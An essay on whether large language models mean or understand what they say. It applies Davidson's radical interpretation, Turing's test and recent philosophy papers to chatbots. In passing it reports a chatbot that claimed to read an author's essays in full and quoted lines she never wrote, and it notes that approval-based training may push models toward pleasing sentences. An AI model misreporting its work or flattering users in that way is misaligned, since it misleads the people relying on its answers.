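# Judging from Behaviour Whether Large Language Models Use and Understand Language

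## What is being asked, and of which system

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further to answer and act on requests. LLMs reply fluently to almost anything a person types, but researchers disagree about whether they use language or only produce strings that human readers cannot help taking as meaningful.

René Descartes granted in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) that someone might build a machine that imitates human speech, but he thought it inconceivable that such a machine could give "an appropriately meaningful answer to whatever is said in its presence", as even the dullest person can. Millière and Buckner (2026) begin their survey of the field, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, with that passage because LLMs appear to do what Descartes ruled out. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of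 whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Like Descartes, Turing treated open-ended conversation as the test, but he expected some machine to pass it.

### How the models are made and what they do

An LLM handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the network takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next token given all the earlier ones, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). An algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce the error. After a vast number of such adjustments, the network completes "To be or not to" with "be", and a program can make it write at length by adding each chosen token to the text and running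 the network again. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but, as Millière and Buckner explain, cannot reliably follow instructions or converse. Engineers add those abilities in posttraining by training the network on sample requests paired with good responses, and then on human rankings of responses. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, describes one more stage, reinforcement learning (training by reward), which gets the model to produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The training data for Claude Opus 5 include more than ten trillion tokens of text, including software code, and more than a billion images, according to Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026).

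By late 2026 the resulting systems do much more than chat. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a model that fills in online forms, does research on the web, installs and tests software, and drafts documents to match the user's own templates. When an instruction is ambiguous and the answer matters, it asks the user and can continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long a human expert would need to do them. In March, Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time at software tasks of roughly 12 hours, though the interval around that figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that progress was still fast and harder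 to measure. Models are weaker at open-ended judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Four questions about one sentence

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and a model produces the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". People who argue over whether this is "real language" may have any of four questions in mind:

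1. Sentence meaning: does the sentence, as produced on this occasion, mean anything?
2. Speaker meaning: does the model mean anything by it?
3. Reference: does the word "Paris" in it pick out the city?
4. Understanding: does the model understand the sentence?

Stone and Stojnić (2026) discuss an almost identical case in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. They argue that when a chatbot outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its ordinary English meaning and is true. They set aside whether the chatbot itself means anything by it. Their argument starts from complaints about false replies. When the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT in 2025 to help her choose among her essays, it replied that it was reading every word and quoted lines she had never written. Anyone who calls those replies false has already taken them to mean something. Stone and Stojnić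 add that a person's words can also mean something the speaker did not have in mind. In their example, a doctor's watch has stopped and two patients have swapped places without the doctor knowing. The doctor points at a room and says that "she" should receive her medication in two hours. By following this instruction, the nurse treats the wrong patient at the wrong time.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue the opposite from two premises: words get their meaning on an occasion from the speaker's intentions, and LLMs have no intentions of the right kind. "A bat is stuck in the window" may be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, depending on what the speaker meant. They extend this to all words, arguing that marks and sounds have no meaning of their own and that the speaker's intention determines which conventions apply.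 ("In the boot" means in a car in Britain and in footwear in Canada.) The doctor's case challenges this view less than it first appears to, because although it shows that meaning can depart from a speaker's intention, the doctor did have an intention. To support the second premise, they claim that LLMs train on text alone. That is no longer true of a model like Claude Opus 5, although training on images does not by itself give a model intentions. Even on their view, people can gain true beliefs from a chatbot's output, so its usefulness does not settle whether it has meaning.

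Speaker meaning is more demanding. On the standard account, which the philosopher Paul Grice gave in 1957, a speaker means something by an utterance when the speaker intends to affect a hearer's state of mind, and intends this to happen through the hearer's recognition of that intention. Here Stone and Stojnić side with the doubters. They point out that posttraining rewards texts that suit the dialogue, and that nothing guarantees it consistently favours texts that convey one particular proposition. So one can hold that a sentence means something even though the model that produced it means nothing by it, just as the words on an automatic sign at a railway station can mean that the train is late without the sign meaning anything by them.

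Whether a model's words refer to things depends largely on one's theory of names. Saul Kripke held that a name refers through a chain of uses that leads back to an original naming, so people can refer to Aristotle while knowing almost nothing about him. The people who wrote the training text stood in such chains, and a model's "Paris" might inherit its link to the city from them. Millière and Buckner trace this argument to Mandelkern and Linzen. They trace the difficulty with it to Kripke, who required anyone who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing, an intention a model may lack. Some philosophers reply that a model's design, which reproduces past usage, takes the place of that intention; others drop the requirement.

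Understanding is the least settled of the four. A person who understands the sentence about Paris can say what would make it false, draw conclusions from it, and go to the right city for an appointment at a French ministry. The worry about LLMs, as Shanahan (2022) put it in *Talking About Large Language Models*, is that learning that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" does not yet amount to knowing that Burundi lies south of Rwanda.

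The questions to judge from behaviour are whether a system means something by what it says (speaker meaning) and whether it understands language. Whether the sentences themselves have meaning does not settle either question. Reference matters where a criterion requires a connection between a speaker's words and the things they are about. A signaller is anything that emits patterns someone might take for messages, such as a person, a bee, a pulsar or an LLM. A language user is a signaller that itself means something by what it emits.

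In *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, Wallis (2026) proposes that LLMs use language without understanding it, but reports no experiment in support. Wallis compares them to a child in an example of Ludwig Wittgenstein's, whom builders train to bring a slab when they call "slab!" and a block when they call "block!". On Wallis's reading, the child can do this before it has any idea that "slab" names a kind of thing, because the sound need only set off a practised activity. The example shows that "use" is ambiguous. In a thin sense, to use language is to produce and respond to words in ways that work, as the child does. In the full sense, it is to mean something by those words, and only this makes a language user. Understanding is also possible without use, since many people can follow a foreign language that they cannot speak.

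### The object under judgment

Nobody can judge whether "the model" understands language without first saying what "the model" is. Shanahan's December 2022 essay, written when the typical system was much simpler than today's, drew the basic distinction between the bare model, which is the architecture plus the trained weights, and the system that engineers build around it. Even a plain question-answering program needed such a system. Its designers placed an invented transcript, hidden from the user, before each query. The transcript showed a knowledgeable assistant answering questions, so that the most likely continuation of the text would be an answer. Shanahan thought it a category mistake to credit the bare model with beliefs. Crediting the whole system with beliefs at least made sense, but Shanahan still concluded that a simple question-answering system had none. Systems that consulted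 reference works, took in images or controlled robots were then recent additions. Shanahan found talk of belief more compelling where a system could check its words against something outside itself, but still urged caution.

The distinction has held up better than the verdict, because products now routinely include tools and images. The essay's claim that the bare model fundamentally only predicts sequences is also open to objection. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy, which means mistaking a network's training objective for a full description of what the network learned to do.

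The result of a test can depend on which system is tested. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 to the public. Both run on the same weights, but Fable 5 has added safeguards. Where these take effect, its scores resemble those of another model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Mythos 5 and Fable 5 would give different results.

Another candidate is the running conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, holds that users talk to virtual entities tied to conversation threads, not to abstract models or pieces of hardware. Hardware is a poor candidate because, as Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?*, successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, while a single processor serves many conversations at once. The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that almost nothing except the transcript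 connects one step to the next, so the lasting partner in conversation is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin answer by pointing to attention, the part of the network that carries information forward from earlier tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate links to earlier positions (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, over 100 earlier tokens). That is far more than a transcript holds, but it doesn't settle whether there is one lasting speaker.

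The question may also be about a character, Keeling and Street's (2026) term for the person-like things that an LLM can simulate, with dispositions that at least appear stable. Characters matter to a judge because a model's statements about itself may vary with them. In one test in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B a role to play and asked whether it was a large language model. Its answer was that it was both a large language model and an engineer. When they shifted its internal activity away from its usual assistant character, without changing its weights, its answer was that it was not a large language model.

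The broadest object of judgement is the whole system, including its tools and memory. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes when a task involves more text than it can take in at once, and can search the earlier text. Someone who checks whether it stands by something it wrote hours ago may therefore be testing the notes as well as the network. An outside observer sees only what a whole system does in a particular conversation and character. A judgement based on behaviour therefore applies first to the whole system, and applying it to the network requires further argument.

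### Two opposed answers

Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argued in an article that LLMs are useful to linguistics, and in December 2025 two commentaries on it gave opposite answers. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, holds that a language user's goal is to do things with words, such as working out what others have in mind or persuading them. Critics had complained that ChatGPT failed to draw the tree diagram that one linguistic theory assigns to a sentence. Lupyan replies that a highly competent five-year-old cannot draw one either, and "What counts is use!" In an informal experiment, people and GPT-5 wrote grammatical sentences with as little meaning as possible, and readers rated the two sets about equally meaningless. Base models struggled to produce such sentences, which is another reason to specify which system is being judged.

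Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, treat language as an internal system of the human brain that builds hierarchical structures of thought and develops in children from very little input. They argue that LLMs analyse strings of words, need enormous amounts of data, and fail to separate possible languages from impossible ones. Two studies they cite found that models made no distinction between normal English and English written backwards. They conclude that an LLM in its present probabilistic form can never be a genuine language system, however closely its behaviour resembles one.

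Part of this case is weak. Millière and Buckner collect evidence that LLMs do track hierarchical structure. One common test is whether a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" despite the nearer singular noun, and models generally pass such tests. When researchers erased the information about number from a model's internal activity, its verb agreement got worse, so the model had been relying on that information. The result on reversed English is evidence about how LLMs learn, but a model can learn a language no child could and still learn English. The remaining disagreement is about what counts as language. Bolhuis and colleagues would withhold the word from a probabilistic model whatever it did in conversation, while Lupyan grants it for proficient use, whatever the machinery, so more transcripts would not settle it.

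A judge has to choose a criterion before looking at any output. The American philosophers Donald Davidson and Richard Rorty offer two very different ones. The judge then decides whether behaviour could satisfy the chosen criterion at all. If the criterion requires a certain past or mechanism, conversation can only be indirect evidence. Next, the judge grades the behaviour by how easily a system could produce it by imitating its training text. The judge also considers what people know about the source, which for an LLM is a good deal, including that engineers built it to produce text like ours. Finally, the judge considers comparisons with other sources, which hold only if the sources are alike in whatever made the sentences good evidence. This condition applies to the common argument that we should call an LLM's sentences language because everyone would do so if the same sentences came from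 an unknown transmitter in space.

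## Davidson's method for interpreting an unknown speaker

Donald Davidson (1917–2003) approached meaning without trying to define it. According to Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, he asked what a person would have to know to understand someone else's speech, and what evidence could support that knowledge without taking meaning for granted. Davidson answered that the person would need a theory of the conditions under which the speaker's sentences are true. The evidence for it would be which sentences the speaker accepts as true, and when. He called building such a theory from observed behaviour alone radical interpretation. Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, counts this combination of a theory of truth and radical interpretation among the few really new approaches to meaning of its period.

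### From "gavagai" to a theory of a language

The idea came from Davidson's mentor, the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and one of them exclaims "Gavagai!" The linguist thinks that in his place she would be inclined to say "Lo, a rabbit!", so she writes that down as a provisional translation. Her manual pairs their sentences with sentences of her own, whereas Davidson's interpreter pairs each sentence with a condition in the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* stresses this difference, which matters because someone could have a perfect manual for translating Urdu into Finnish and understand neither language.

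The interpreter states each condition in a T-sentence. In Davidson's 1973 paper *Radical Interpretation*, a man called Kurt says "Es regnet", and the interpreter might propose:

"Es regnet", spoken by Kurt at time t, is true if and only if it is raining near Kurt at t.

She avoids writing "means that it is raining" because meaning is what she is trying to explain.

The interpreter's evidence is which sentences Kurt holds true. Davidson thought she could often detect this before knowing what a sentence means, much as we can see someone agree firmly with a remark in a language we don't speak. She can't yet identify more detailed beliefs. Bennett (1985), in *Critical notice of Davidson's Inquiries into Truth and Interpretation*, reconstructs the reason using the example of a dog that has chased a cat up a tree. Nobody can say whether the dog thinks of the cat as a furry enemy or as the thing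 it chased yesterday. Holding true is a single attitude that a speaker can take to any sentence. Bennett doubts that this removes the difficulty, since the interpreter must still distinguish holding a sentence true from finding it plausible or desirable.

After enough observations, the interpreter might conclude that these speakers hold "Gavagai!" true when, and only when, they can see a rabbit. To get from this claim about their psychology to the T-sentence, according to which "Gavagai!" is true when a rabbit is visible, she has to assume that they are usually right about rabbits in plain view.

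She can't collect T-sentences one at a time for ever, because a language has no longest sentence. Davidson (1967), in *Truth and Meaning*, illustrates the solution with the phrase "the father of", which we can put in front of "Annette" any number of times. Two rules cover the whole endless series: "Annette" refers to Annette, and "the father of" plus a name refers to the father of whoever the name refers to. A tiny theory for German works the same way:

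- "Schnee" refers to snow, and "Gras" refers to grass.
- "ist weiss" is true of white things, and "ist grün" is true of green things.
- A name followed by one of these predicates makes a true sentence if and only if the predicate is true of what the name refers to.
- Two sentences joined by "und" make a true sentence if and only if both are true.

These rules entail that "Schnee ist weiss und Gras ist grün" is true if and only if snow is white and grass is green. Two names and two predicates give four simple sentences, "und" joins those into sixteen pairs, and the interpreter can apply the "und" rule again without limit. Davidson claimed that describing what speakers can do requires such a theory, but he did not claim that speakers know the theory or carry it in their brains.

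The rules also help with T-sentences that are true but give the wrong meaning. "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green" is one example, since snow is white and grass is green. Davidson replied that a theory has to get every other sentence right too. If the interpreter reached the odd result by making "Schnee" refer to grass, she would go wrong as soon as Kurt pointed at a snowdrift and said "Das ist Schnee". Sentences with words like "this", "here" and "now" are an especially sensitive test because their truth changes with the speaker and the moment. Bennett thinks Davidson should have made them central. It is easy to pair "It rains somewhere at some time" with an irrelevant truth, such as that diamonds are harder than glass, but very hard to do that with "It is raining here now".

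Even so, the requirements of truth and structure did not rule out every bad theory. Koťátko (2025), in *Struktura, intence a automatismy řeči* ("structure, intentions and the automatisms of speech"), gives the example of a theory on which "John is a spy" is true if and only if John is a spy and a certain author either did or did not write a certain novel. The added clause is always true, so it never causes a wrong prediction about truth, but nobody who says "John is a spy" means it. Philosophers who developed the approach therefore also required T-sentences to fit what the interpreter supposes about the speaker's beliefs and intentions, so that the speaker's words and other actions make sense together.

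### Solving for belief and meaning together

Whether a person holds a sentence true depends on what the sentence means and what the person believes. Kurt may say "Es regnet" because it means that it is raining and he believes that it is. He would say the same words at the same moment if they meant that the sun was shining and he wrongly believed that it was. The interpreter can observe only that Kurt holds the sentence true, so she needs to know either its meaning or his belief to work out the other.

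Davidson's solution is to hold belief as fixed as possible while working out meaning. Following the principle of charity, the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about plain matters. Without this constraint, she could attribute any beliefs whatsoever to Kurt, and his words could then mean anything. Once she has a working theory, she can begin to attribute mistakes to him, provided she can see how he came to make them.

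Suppose, with invented numbers, that the interpreter hears Kurt say "Es regnet" on twenty occasions, eighteen when it is raining near him and two when it is dry. This alone is little evidence of a link with rain, because in a wet enough month he would say almost any sentence in the rain about 90% of the time. So she asks him "Es regnet?" on twenty further dry days, and he dissents each time. The link now looks real, but she still has to explain the two exceptions.

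On both of those days, she finds, a garden sprinkler was spraying Kurt's window. Perhaps "Es regnet" means that water is falling outside, whatever its source. On that reading Kurt is right all twenty times, whereas if the sentence means that it is raining, he is right only eighteen times. But if she only counted correct statements, she could improve any reading by adding a clause for each exception, and Kurt would never be wrong. She does better to ask whether a mistake would be understandable. Kurt was indoors and could see drops on the glass but not the sprinkler, so a person who meant rain would probably have made the same mistake.

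She can also test the two readings. She takes Kurt outside, shows him the sprinkler under a clear sky and repeats the sentence. If he now rejects it, his belief has changed but the meaning has not. If he looks at the sprinkler and still agrees, this supports the wider meaning. Related sentences and actions also provide evidence. Someone who accepts "Wenn es regnet, sind Wolken am Himmel" (when it rains, there are clouds in the sky) and who puts away his umbrella on seeing the sprinkler probably means rain. Davidson accepts that charity does not select a single theory when no test separates two of them.

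Davidson also made a stronger claim for the principle of charity, that disagreement is intelligible only against a background of massive agreement. Bennett sees no reason to believe this. He thinks a creature with unreliable senses and a weak intellect could be wrong about most simple things. He still recommends starting from the assumption that a speaker is right, because explaining an error requires some theory of the speaker's mind. Interpreting Kurt requires only this weaker version of charity.

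### Mrs Malaprop and the passing theory

So far the interpreter has been building one theory of one language and improving it as she goes. In *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*, Davidson argued that conversation needs something more flexible. The title comes from Mrs Malaprop in Richard Brinsley Sheridan's comedy *The Rivals* (1775), who says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets. Her hearers understand her easily because the absurd dictionary meaning alerts them to the mistake and the sound of her words leads them to the ones she wanted.

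Davidson distinguishes a hearer's prior theory, which is how the hearer is prepared to interpret a speaker, from the passing theory, which is how the hearer does interpret the speaker on a particular occasion. When Mrs Malaprop says "epitaph", the word means an inscription on a tomb in the hearer's prior theory but an epithet in the passing theory. She intends her hearers to use a theory in which it means epithet, and she succeeds when they do. The word has to take on the whole role of "epithet", so if someone asks her which "epitaph" in the poem she likes best, the hearers should expect her to name a descriptive word or phrase.

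This caused trouble for a view that Davidson himself had helped to spread, that people understand each other because they share a system of meanings they learned beforehand. The passing theory is systematic and shared, but the hearers worked it out only when she spoke. They had learned the prior theory beforehand, but she did not share it. Davidson concluded that there is no such thing as a language, if a language is what many philosophers and linguists have taken it to be. Pietroski (1994), in *A Defense of Derangement*, stresses that condition. Davidson was denying only that any one thing has a finite theory, consists of conventions learned in advance, and also makes communication succeed by being shared.

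A speaker also cannot mean just anything by a word. In *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty tells Alice that by "glory" he means "a nice knock-down argument", and he admits that she could not have known this. Davidson says that Humpty Dumpty therefore fails to mean it. A critic had accused the philosopher Keith Donnellan of holding Humpty Dumpty's theory of meaning. Donnellan answered that he could end his reply with "There's glory for you" and readers would understand him. Davidson agrees, because Donnellan had good reason to expect his readers to recognise the allusion.

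According to Davidson, a person's linguistic ability is the ability to arrive at matching passing theories with other people, time after time. No strict rules govern this process, and people rely on "wit, luck, and wisdom" as well as their vocabulary and grammar. Everyone needs this ability, since every new nickname or visitor's name requires a small change of theory. Mrs Malaprop is understood despite getting several conventions wrong, while a speaker who knew all the conventions but could not adjust would not understand a new nickname. On this view, skill in adjustment distinguishes a speaker, and experiments that give models new or misused words test this skill more directly than vocabulary questions do.

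Bennett thinks Davidson made a modest point look radical. Two hearers who have not conferred will usually repair a slip in the same way, which suggests to Bennett that both are unknowingly following shared rules. He also accuses Davidson of confusing what is enough for communication with what is important to it, since shared conventions could fall short of being enough and still account for most of how people communicate. In 1992 the philosophers Dorit Bar-On and Mark Risjord added that we make sense of malapropisms only because we expect people to follow conventions in general, and that our usual reaction to a slip is to correct it.

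Pietroski replies that a person who says "you mean epithet, not epitaph" must already have understood Mrs Malaprop, and that this understanding is what needs explaining. Besides, Donnellan had made no mistake for anyone to correct. Pietroski grants that people may rely on prior knowledge, perhaps including an innate grammar, for much of their interpreting. He denies only that communication succeeds because people share that knowledge.

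That concession brings him close to the modest point Bennett would accept. Their remaining disagreement matters when the speaker is a machine. If repairs follow rules, even rules nobody has managed to write down, a network trained on a lot of human conversation might learn them as it learns spelling. Pietroski holds that repairs draw on general intelligence, which no list of rules captures. If he is right, a machine that coped with many kinds of unforeseen misuse would be doing something more impressive than learning rules.

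### A chatbot in Kurt's place

A chatbot could take Kurt's place and exchange only typed text with the interpreter. Its words would look like English, so she would skip all the early work and assume from the start that "Paris" refers to Paris and "rain" to rain. If the conversation went well, she might feel that it had confirmed her reading.

But it is harder to tell what this speaker holds true. Koťátko points out that designers usually make a model choose at random among several highly probable continuations, so the same question can get different answers. The interpreter can allow for this by asking many times, and Davidson noted in 1967 that people hold sentences true to different degrees. Bennett's worry about telling truth from desirability is more serious here than it was with Kurt, because human rankings of replies shaped the chatbot's training, and it may produce a sentence because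 people tend to like it.

More seriously, she can no longer match sentences to circumstances. With Kurt she could watch the weather change and see his answers change with it. The chatbot can't observe any weather, and if it writes "It is raining here now", "here" refers to no obvious place. She has to rely mainly on sentences that stay true or false throughout the conversation, and Bennett showed that an interpreter can easily match those with the wrong facts.

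A very small vocabulary is enough to show the problem. Suppose the chatbot uses only three names of cities, three names of countries and the phrase "is the capital of". It affirms that Paris is the capital of France, Rome of Italy and Madrid of Spain, and it rejects the other six combinations. Here are two readings of its words, with "is the capital of" meaning the same in both:

| The chatbot's word | English reading | Shifted reading |
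|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | Paris | Rome |
| "Rome" | Rome | Madrid |
| "Madrid" | Madrid | Paris |
| "France" | France | Italy |
| "Italy" | Italy | Spain |
| "Spain" | Spain | France |

On the shifted reading, "Paris is the capital of France" is true if and only if Rome is the capital of Italy, which it is. "Paris is the capital of Spain" is true if and only if Rome is the capital of France, which it isn't. All nine sentences have the same truth values as on the English reading. The chatbot is therefore right about all nine on both readings, so charity gives the interpreter no reason to prefer one reading to the other.

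A defender of the shifted reading can accommodate more text by reinterpreting new phrases too. Suppose the chatbot learns the phrase "is north of" and affirms "Rome is north of Madrid". On the shifted reading, this would falsely put Madrid north of Paris. But the defender can reinterpret "is north of" so that it holds between Rome and Madrid, Rome and Paris, and Madrid and Paris, with each pair taken in that order. Every sentence using the phrase then keeps its original truth value.

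The same repair works for any one-to-one reshuffling π of the things a language is about. If a name referred to a, it now refers to π(a). If a predicate F was true of a, it is now true of π(a), and relations change in the same way. The sentence "a is F" is true on the new reading exactly when it was true on the old one. So are sentences with "all" and "some", because the reshuffling neither loses nor adds anything.

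The shifted reading is certainly clumsier, and the interpreter would be right to reject it. Her best reason is that the network learned its words from text written by English speakers, who used "Paris" to refer to Paris. But she knows this from outside the conversation.

In Kurt's case, too, several theories can fit all the evidence equally well. Davidson followed Quine in accepting this indeterminacy of interpretation. For example, one theory might take "rabbit" to refer to things that stand in some fixed relation to rabbits, and then adjust the other words to compensate. Davidson thought this no more worrying than having two temperature scales. Water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and at 0 degrees Celsius, but this doesn't make its freezing point vague. The comparison works for Kurt because any theory that fits the evidence must still make "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him.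 It fails for the chatbot because the readings that fit the evidence disagree about which facts make its sentences true. "Paris is the capital of France" depends on Paris according to one reading and on Rome according to the other.

The interpreter could recover some of the evidence she had with Kurt by sending photographs of wet and dry streets, asking each time whether it is raining, and checking whether the answers match the photographs. In his later work, Davidson also required triangulation, in which two creatures respond to the same thing and to each other's responses, and a history that connects the speaker's words with its own dealings with the kinds of things those words are about.

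### Tricks without intentions

A chatbot might still show the skill Davidson prized, adjusting to what other people say. Koťátko asks how much of that skill we can describe without attributing any beliefs or intentions to an LLM. He limits himself to terms such as "setting", "registering" and "choosing a probable continuation". His first example is Mrs Malaprop.

Suppose she makes her remark about epitaphs while a group is discussing a poem. A literal reply might be "I share your fondness for epitaphs, but I can't find any here." A reply to what she meant would ask which of the epithets she finds especially effective. Koťátko describes how a system could arrive at the second, helpful reply. It detects that "derangement" and "epitaphs" are extremely improbable at this point in the conversation, finds words that would be probable there, picks the pair most like the ones she used, and continues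 as though she had said "arrangement" and "epithets". Which reply the system gives may depend on how it was trained for approval. A reviewer of the article reported that GPT-4.5 tended to go along with what the speaker meant, while DeepSeek R1 tended to keep to the conventional meaning. Both models date from early 2025.

Koťátko describes a possible mechanism but did not test whether any model works this way. The mechanism covers less than a passing theory, because it corrects only one sentence, whereas Davidson's hearer gives "epitaph" the whole role of "epithet" for as long as the conversation requires. It also depends on the wrong word resembling the right one, so it would not help with Donnellan's "glory", which a system could understand only by drawing on the earlier dispute and on Lewis Carroll. Someone testing a chatbot should therefore continue the conversation after the first good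 reply and include misuses in which the wrong word sounds nothing like the right one.

Koťátko uses his other example against Davidson himself. Pavel tells Karel that Martial wrote excellent epigrams. This is what Pavel means, but he knows that Karel confuses epigrams with epitaphs, and he hopes that Karel's answer will amuse the others present. For Davidson, an utterance gets its literal meaning when the hearer interprets it as the speaker intends. Pavel intends Karel to take the sentence to be about epitaphs, but it is still plainly about epigrams. Koťátko concludes that convention must sometimes fix what an utterance means.

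An LLM could do the same. Koťátko imagines a system set to produce replies that people welcome. It has detected that Karel says "epigram" where others would say "epitaph", and that people laugh when he does, so it produces a sentence containing "epigram". This description doesn't mention a wish to embarrass Karel. Koťátko adds that people, too, often keep a conversation going out of habit, with one stock phrase prompting the next. He concludes that intentions do not distinguish all human talk from machine output.

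Koťátko's examples show that clever conversational moves are weak evidence of intentions, because a system could make them without having any. They don't show that LLMs lack intentions, and he says he is neutral on this. A physiologist could describe Pavel's speech entirely in terms of nerves and muscles, and Pavel would still have meant to tease his friend. Davidson's interpreter credits a speaker with intentions when those intentions make sense of a long run of words and actions taken together, and Koťátko's two episodes are too short for that.

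Koťátko ends by predicting that if people come to question AI systems, argue with them and act on their answers every day, they will eventually find it absurd to deny that the systems make assertions. In his view, everyday practice alone decides what counts as an assertion, so philosophers who still denied it would be objecting to ordinary language. He may be right about the word "assertion". But people could call a chatbot's replies assertions without anyone having compared those replies with the things they are supposed to be about, in the way the interpreter compared Kurt's words with the rain.

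## What Davidson required of a machine, and which requirements current models meet

Davidson applied the same comparison to computers in two essays from 1990, *Turing's Test* and *Representation and Interpretation*. He saw no reason in principle why an artificial object could not think and mean things by its words, but he denied that anyone could tell whether one did from typed conversation alone.

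### Bringing the object into the open

In the version of Turing's game that Davidson discusses, the hidden person is a woman, and the computer's score is the percentage of trials in which the interrogator mistakes it for her. Davidson sympathised with hiding both from the interrogator. If he learned that his best friend had hatched from an egg or was made of silicon, he would change his mind about what people can be made of, but not about whether his friend could think. He was less happy with the contest, because it rewards tricks. Even a pebble connected to a terminal would get a score, since an interrogator might mistake its silence for a woman's refusal to cooperate. An object might also be able to think and still be easy to tell from a person.

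He therefore proposed a Modified Test, in which an interrogator has to decide whether a single object thinks. Suppose its answers look like English, are grammatical, suit the questions and each other, and seem to show knowledge of the world. Davidson says this cannot all be accident, so there must be thought behind the answers. That thought could belong to a person typing the replies, so Davidson has someone truthfully tell the interrogator that the object works on its own. Even then, a programmer could have settled what the words stand for and given the object only rules for combining them. The words would then have the meaning the programmer gave them, but the object would mean nothing by them.

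Nobody wrote such rules for an LLM, but the people who wrote its training text knew English and knew about the world, so the same doubt arises. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* similarly argues that ChatGPT's outputs have meaning and truth-values derivatively, through the intentions behind its design.

More questions won't help the interrogator, because in Davidson's view she can tell that the object means something only if she can tell what it means. People normally work out what a speaker means by seeing that she is a person and assuming she learned her words as people do, or by observing what she is responding to when she speaks. The terminal prevents both. Davidson wrote that the trouble with Turing's test is that it "does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed". He did not object to the interrogator having only outward behaviour to go on.

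So the interrogator must be able to see the object, not just communicate with it through a terminal, and its body then matters. It must respond to many of the things she notices, and she must be able to see that it does. It need not have human sense organs, since blind people perceive the same things as sighted people by other means. Davidson did not know how much like a person it would have to be. He thought it most sensible to treat thinking as a matter of degree, as it is in a developing child.

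### Dogs and cogs

Suppose the interrogator can see the object and its surroundings, and the object does well. It says "That's a dog" when a dog is in range, and it uses its other words as accurately as she uses hers. If it were a person, she could assume that experience of dogs had taught it the word. She can't assume this of a computer, because an engineer may have given it the same response by installing a camera and a program.

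Davidson's history condition is that a speaker's words trace back to its own dealings with things of the kind they are about. He explains why history matters with a person who has never seen or heard of dogs but has grown up among "cogs", a different kind of creature that looks exactly like a dog. When this person first meets a dog and says "That's a dog", he is mistaken, because his word "dog" applies to cogs. Yet nothing in his present behaviour separates him from someone who means dog. If a computer has no experience of either animal, nothing in its past connects the word with dogs or with cogs, and Davidson sees no reason to think that the computer means anything at all by it.

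The condition applies to the most basic words, and Davidson admitted that he could not say exactly what kind of history each sort of thought needs. In one of his stricter examples, someone born long after the American Civil War cannot remember it, however much they have heard about it. But he also held that someone can know a person just by having corresponded with them, so an exchange of letters can count as dealing with someone. There may therefore be a stronger case that a chatbot knows the person it is talking to than that it knows about dogs.

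Even with the history condition, we can judge a machine's mind by observation. We don't know roughly what past a machine has had, as we do with a human speaker, but we can watch it long enough to see it acquire a history.

### What a thinker can do without

In *Representation and Interpretation*, Davidson imagines removing features from a person to see whether a thinker remains, and then asks what a computer would need to gain to become one. A thinker doesn't need a human birth or human materials, and he would accept one made of reconstituted orange juice if it could do what we do. Size and shape matter only where they interfere with communicating beliefs, feelings and intentions. A thinker must have a history, and it must have learned a great deal from causal interactions with the world.

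The computers of 1990 chiefly lacked breadth. A computer could tell a traveller that Alitalia Flight 19 left Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30, but it did not know this, because it did not know what a flight was or that Tuesday was a day of the week. Engineers could add those facts, but Davidson held that having even one belief requires having a great many others. The same is true of desires. To play chess, a machine would have to want to win, which requires a general idea of winning, of rules, and of activities that people pursue for their own sake. Its desire to win would also have to compete with other desires and weaken after repeated disappointment.

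Davidson argued that knowing a machine's program does not reveal what the machine thinks or means, or whether it means anything. A program specifies which marks to produce from which other marks, but not what any of them stand for. Similarly, someone who copied a person molecule by molecule could know all about the copy's chemistry without knowing what it was thinking. Davidson did not conclude that a machine running a program can't mean anything.

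In Davidson's second illustration, a drowsy man counting sheep forgets the words "sheep" and "goat". He can still list the goats as animals 3, 9, 10 and 11, but he can't frame a general claim about goats, such as that they have horns. Similarly, an engineer might describe every state of a machine but lack the categories that group those states into beliefs and desires. Those categories also depend on standards of reasonableness, which an engineer doesn't need in order to describe a program. For example, if we are sure a woman believes that Honolulu is west of Tahiti, we should hesitate to interpret anything she says as meaning that Tahiti is west of Honolulu.

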